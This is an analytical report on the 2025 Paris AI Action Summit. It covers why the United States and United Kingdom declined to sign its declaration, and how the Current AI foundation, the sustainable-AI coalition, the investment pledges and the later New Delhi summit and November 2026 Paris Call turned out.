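- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI must stay free from ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive, and would never replace human beings.

Vance attacked by name the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He said his administration "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, clearly meaning China. He said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* put at the top. He left before Macron and Ursula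 von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke.

Tasioulas and colleagues inferred the reasons for the refusal from this speech, but the declaration itself gives some reason to doubt that inference. It contains no regulation. It warns against market concentration, as Vance did when he complained of rules that favour incumbents, and it expresses the same hope that AI will be good for workers. Tasioulas and colleagues pointed out these overlaps themselves.

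Press reports about the negotiations are better evidence, though they rest on unnamed officials. The Times reported that the administration opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. An official from a signatory country who was at the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The two accounts are compatible, and both concern passages that are in the text. The objection to environmental wording returned during France's G7 presidency in 2026, when French officials said that the United States would not commit to tackling the environmental impact of technology in a joint declaration, according to E&E News' *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*.

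A source close to the organisers told Reuters that they had expected the American refusal. Heise's *AI summit in Paris* reported that France afterwards tried to play down the declaration's importance. Macron answered Vance indirectly, saying that he too wanted less red tape but that people would reject AI unless regulation made it trustworthy. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) reported that Bouverot had opened the summit alongside Macron with a call for inclusivity and consensus. She does not seem to have commented publicly on either refusal at the time.

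### Reactions to the declaration

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted greater urgency on AI's risks, its economic effects and the need for democracies to keep the lead. His criticism went beyond the safety paragraph, and the point about democracies would have been awkward in a text that China was to sign.

Others did criticize the wording. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the declaration failed to build on the safety commitments of the earlier summits and offered no tools for holding companies accountable. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, who focused more on existing harms, said it did not adequately address those either. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique attributed its weakness to the number of countries involved, since seeking the lowest common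 denominator tends to produce platitudes. On fundamental rights, she said, the signatories had "just committed to talking more", though she had some hope for the energy observatory.

The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign. Tegmark, its president, said afterwards that the weakness of the text had "led countries not to sign". His explanation matches what Britain said about national security, but not anything reported about the United States.

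The declaration also had defenders. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed its shift from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work, though they considered the summit overall a missed opportunity. S. Krishnan, the top official at India's electronics and IT ministry, spoke of "very positive outcomes" for India and the Global South and of a "re-balancing" in the approach to AI, The Wire reported. He said openly that for India innovation came first and regulation second. By CSIS's count, 29 parties signed at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul, so Paris produced the broadest agreement of the three. That breadth has some value, because countries without a frontier developer will live with AI systems that others build. But the declaration was easy to sign because it asked for so little, and CSIS found few concrete actions in it. Some European officials told the think tank that they were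 considering asking for an end to the summits.

Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, thought the argument over who signed the declaration was irrelevant. In his experience, events matter when they produce institutions and money, and he counted the new foundation for public interest AI as one such result.

### Could a stronger safety text have won both signatures?

Different wording probably would not have persuaded both countries to sign, but it could have met Britain's stated objections. A sentence on cyberattacks or biological weapons, of the kind Britain had secured in 2023, would have addressed its complaint about national security, and a clearer division of labour between the UN and other bodies might have addressed the one about governance. If Britain's real motive was to stand with Washington, though, no wording would have persuaded it to sign.

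The organisers would apparently have had to drop inclusion, sustainability and much of the multilateralism to win over the United States. India and many other signatories valed those parts most, and inclusion and sustainability were in the declaration's title. The reported American objections did not concern a lack of safety language, and adding more would have given the United States another reason not to sign, since Vance had just dismissed the subject. A short statement on security threats alone might have come closer to suiting both the United States and the United Kingdom. But Vance meant authoritarian regimes when he spoke of such threats, so a version that suited him would very likely have lost China's support.

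None of this explains why the safety paragraph is so thin. The EU and twenty-two of the countries on the Paris list, including China and India, had endorsed wording about "catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" in 2023. Their governments might have resisted a binding commitment, but they had no obvious reason to refuse wording they had already accepted. The Biden administration had accepted it too, and since its successor was going to refuse to sign anyway, leaving the wording out did not help the organisers win US support.

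## The initiatives launched in Paris and what became of them

Bouverot wanted people to judge the summit by its results. On 5 February 2025 she promised members of parliament two concrete initiatives, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI, according to the Assemblée nationale record. But when Céline Calvez, a member of Macron's party, asked what result she hoped for, Bouverot set a looser standard. She said the summit's purpose was too broad to reduce to one point, and the main thing was to get each field moving, through practical action or progress towards consensus. It is easier to check whether the two initiatives delivered anything, because almost any summit can claim progress towards consensus.

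### Current AI

The foundation was to fund open datasets, open-source tools, material in under-represented languages, and small models, which many AI developers need but companies have little reason to give away. Bouverot's example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was trained on structures that biologists had deposited in a public archive over about half a century. This is a good argument for funding datasets, though it also shows that they take a long time to build and that a company with plenty of computing power may be the first to profit from them.

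Bouverot planned for governments to provide half the money, and industry and philanthropy a quarter each. At the February hearing, the committee's chairman, Bruno Fuchs, described the foundation as endowed with €2.5 billion over five years, and she did not correct him. Her AI Commission had asked for an International Fund for Public Interest AI with about €500 million a year, the same total over five years. The match may be a coincidence, but it is the best sign that a proposal she signed in March 2024 survived until the summit. She shares the credit with Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for this theme, who also ran one of the foundation's main funders, the AI Collaborative.

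The foundation started on 11 February 2025 under the name Current AI, with much less money. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) puts the sum at $400 million, from the French government, the AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations and others. The AI Collaborative belongs to the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). A news report, *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, names Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria as contributing governments besides France.

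The larger figure had become a target, and in dollars. The partners aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years, as the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* puts it. They therefore had 16% of the goal at the start. (Clara Chappaz, the AI minister, later told parliament that the initial endowment was 400 million *euros*, which was probably a slip.)

Seventeen months later the total had barely grown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reported in July that commitments had passed $400 million, of which France had provided €100 million. Raising $2.5 billion at an even pace would have required about $700 million by then. If governments were meant to supply half of the first $400 million, France alone covered about half of their share, which suggests that other governments have not yet contributed as much as Bouverot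 hoped.

The foundation had also only just started spending. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, wants to build a "public option" for AI, free to everyone like the World Wide Web. Stanciuc gives an example close to what Bouverot had in mind, a farmer in rural India who might use it to look up a dying plant from a photo, but whose language today's AI handles poorly.

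Some of the money comes from the kind of company whose dominance she had complained about. Bdeir answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders" and expect no return. This settles the question of profit, but a large donor can still influence which projects get money without owning anything. Google can also use open datasets as freely as anyone else. That need not be a reason to refuse its money, because a hospital or a small start-up could use the same data. But the foundation will do little about market concentration if it pays only for data and the same companies still control the computing power.

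### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

In the hearing, Dominique Voynet, a Green member and former environment minister, told Bouverot that Google's carbon emissions had risen by 48% in five years and that AI was pushing countries towards contested solutions such as reviving nuclear plants. In response, Bouverot pointed to small, specialised models and to the coalition. The coalition would set up an observatory to measure AI's impact in data centres, individual queries and industrial uses, and promote more frugal models and hardware.

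France launched the coalition on 11 February with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. It brought together 11 countries, five international organisations and 37 technology companies. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), the record of a hearing on 18 March, Chappaz says the coalition aims to ensure that developers take ecological impact into account, by encouraging smaller models and better use of resources. Neither she nor Bouverot mentioned a limit on energy use or a binding target for members. That made it easy for companies to join, and makes it hard to tell whether the coalition has changed what any of them do.

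The International Energy Agency opened its Energy and AI Observatory in April 2025 and published a report alongside it. The agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. These figures give governments a common starting point, which they did not have when the summit met. But they cover all data centres, including the many that do ordinary computing. Measuring the electricity used by a single query, as Bouverot had proposed, requires data about models and hardware that mostly only the companies have.

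More efficient models would not necessarily reduce AI's total energy use either, because cheaper queries encourage people to make more of them. A coalition that promotes efficiency can therefore achieve its goal while that use keeps rising.

### The observatories on work

Bouverot first told parliament that the coalition would deal with AI's effects on both work and the environment. The organisers eventually separated the two, and work got its own network of observatories, through which existing research bodies in different countries were to share their findings.

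The hearing showed why such a network might be useful. Maud Petit, a centrist member, asked Bouverot on what basis she said AI's effects on employment would be broadly favourable. Bouverot cited work by Aghion, based on French official statistics, which found productivity gains at companies that had invested early in AI. She added that some tasks would disappear, some jobs would suffer more than others, new ones would appear and many would change, so workers needed training. But higher productivity does not necessarily mean more employment. A company that adopts AI early may also grow by taking business from competitors, and a study of adopters would not include the workers who lose their jobs at those competitors. To find them, researchers would have to follow workers across whole industries, ideally using the same definitions in each country.

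Of the initiatives announced in Paris, the network has the fewest visible results. As of late 2026, it does not seem to have published joint figures that would let governments compare hiring or job losses across countries. National statisticians and economists have continued to study the subject, as they would have done without a summit.

### The €109 billion of investment

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure, mainly data centres, the largest figure associated with the summit. The biggest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates, which spoke of €30 billion to €50 billion, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, with €20 billion. Of the summit's figures, this one has the weakest connection to Bouverot. According to the Assemblée nationale record of the March hearing, the committee credited the announcement to Macron, and Chappaz presented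 it as part of the national AI strategy.

There is no evidence that Bouverot negotiated any of these investments. At a committee hearing five days before the summit, Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing member, asked her whether France could attract money on the scale of Stargate, the American data-centre project whose backers had announced $500 billion over four years. Bouverot replied that France could make part of the necessary investment itself but that Europe should pool its strength. She gave no hint of the coming announcement, though she may have known about it, since the president would naturally have wanted to announce the figure himself. She had certainly helped to make the case for France, recommending its largely carbon-free electricity to the committee for training models, and the summit gave investors an occasion to commit money.

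The €109 billion is also a total of intended investments, from different investors on different timetables, and is a poor measure of how much anyone has built. Benoît Tabaka of Google France named two obstacles at the February hearing: available land and available power are often in different places, and companies were waiting for Europe's AI rules to settle. A proper account of the pledges would list the sites under construction, their power connections and the money spent, and would exclude projects planned before the summit.

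Even so, Current AI's first $400 million was less than half of one per cent of that sum. The ratio matters to anyone who hoped that public interest AI would balance commercial AI. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a dataset costs far less than a data centre and the investors expect to earn their money back.

### Bouverot's later posts and the New Delhi summit

Bouverot stayed on as special envoy after the summit, with the wider title. She also has a formal role in French domestic policy as co-chair of the Council on AI and Digital Affairs, which advises the government. Her co-chair, Guillaume Poupard, was the summit's envoy for trust in AI. Both of her roles are advisory or diplomatic, so French decisions on AI since February 2025 cannot be assumed to be hers.

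The next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. India kept much of the Paris approach. The Indian organisers built the programme around people, planet and progress, the first two of which come from the title of the Paris declaration. They divided the work among seven groups, whose subjects included access to AI resources, skills, science and economic development. One group dealt with safe and trusted AI, whereas safety had been one of five themes in Paris.

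At the New Delhi summit, leading AI companies made new voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test them better across languages. Bouverot had not wanted more voluntary commitments, but she had given tests of a model's competence in a given language as an example of what companies should publish. The United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed the New Delhi declaration after refusing the one in Paris. India showed that a broad text focused on development could win both countries' support, but the declaration was also non-binding and required little of anyone.

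### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many by video, for a meeting on the safety of the most advanced models. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero also supported it. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reported.

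The list was still open, and a version the Dutch government published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. If the Dutch list is right, Britain signed a French text on AI in 2026 after rejecting the 2025 one. The new text covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which supports the view that Britain's earlier complaint about national security was sincere.

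The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. They accepted that everyone in the AI industry is accountable according to their role, and governments recognised a need for clear rules on liability when a system does large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories also promised to share information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

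Several of these promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but nobody has said who decides when that is. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a company could satisfy by attending a meeting. The promise to publish evaluations is firmer, because outsiders can see whether the results appear.

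That promise also resembles Bouverot's July 2024 proposal to keep national-security tests private and make other results public. No public source shows that she worked on the declaration, and her name does not appear in it or among its signatories.

With the Paris Call, France returned to the subject of safety. The text centres on misuse and loss of control, as Bletchley did, and contains nothing about jobs, culture or energy. This focus narrowed its support. Most of the countries that signed the declaration of February 2025, including India, were not on either list of signatories in November 2026. The governments' reasoning has changed less. In the version on the Élysée website, the signatories say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", which fits what Macron had said about trust in his reply to Vance.

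France has also begun doing some of the testing itself. Its national institute for AI safety, INESIA, published its first work on 7 December 2026. According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), France is far behind the United States and China in building models and is trying to gain influence through safety instead.
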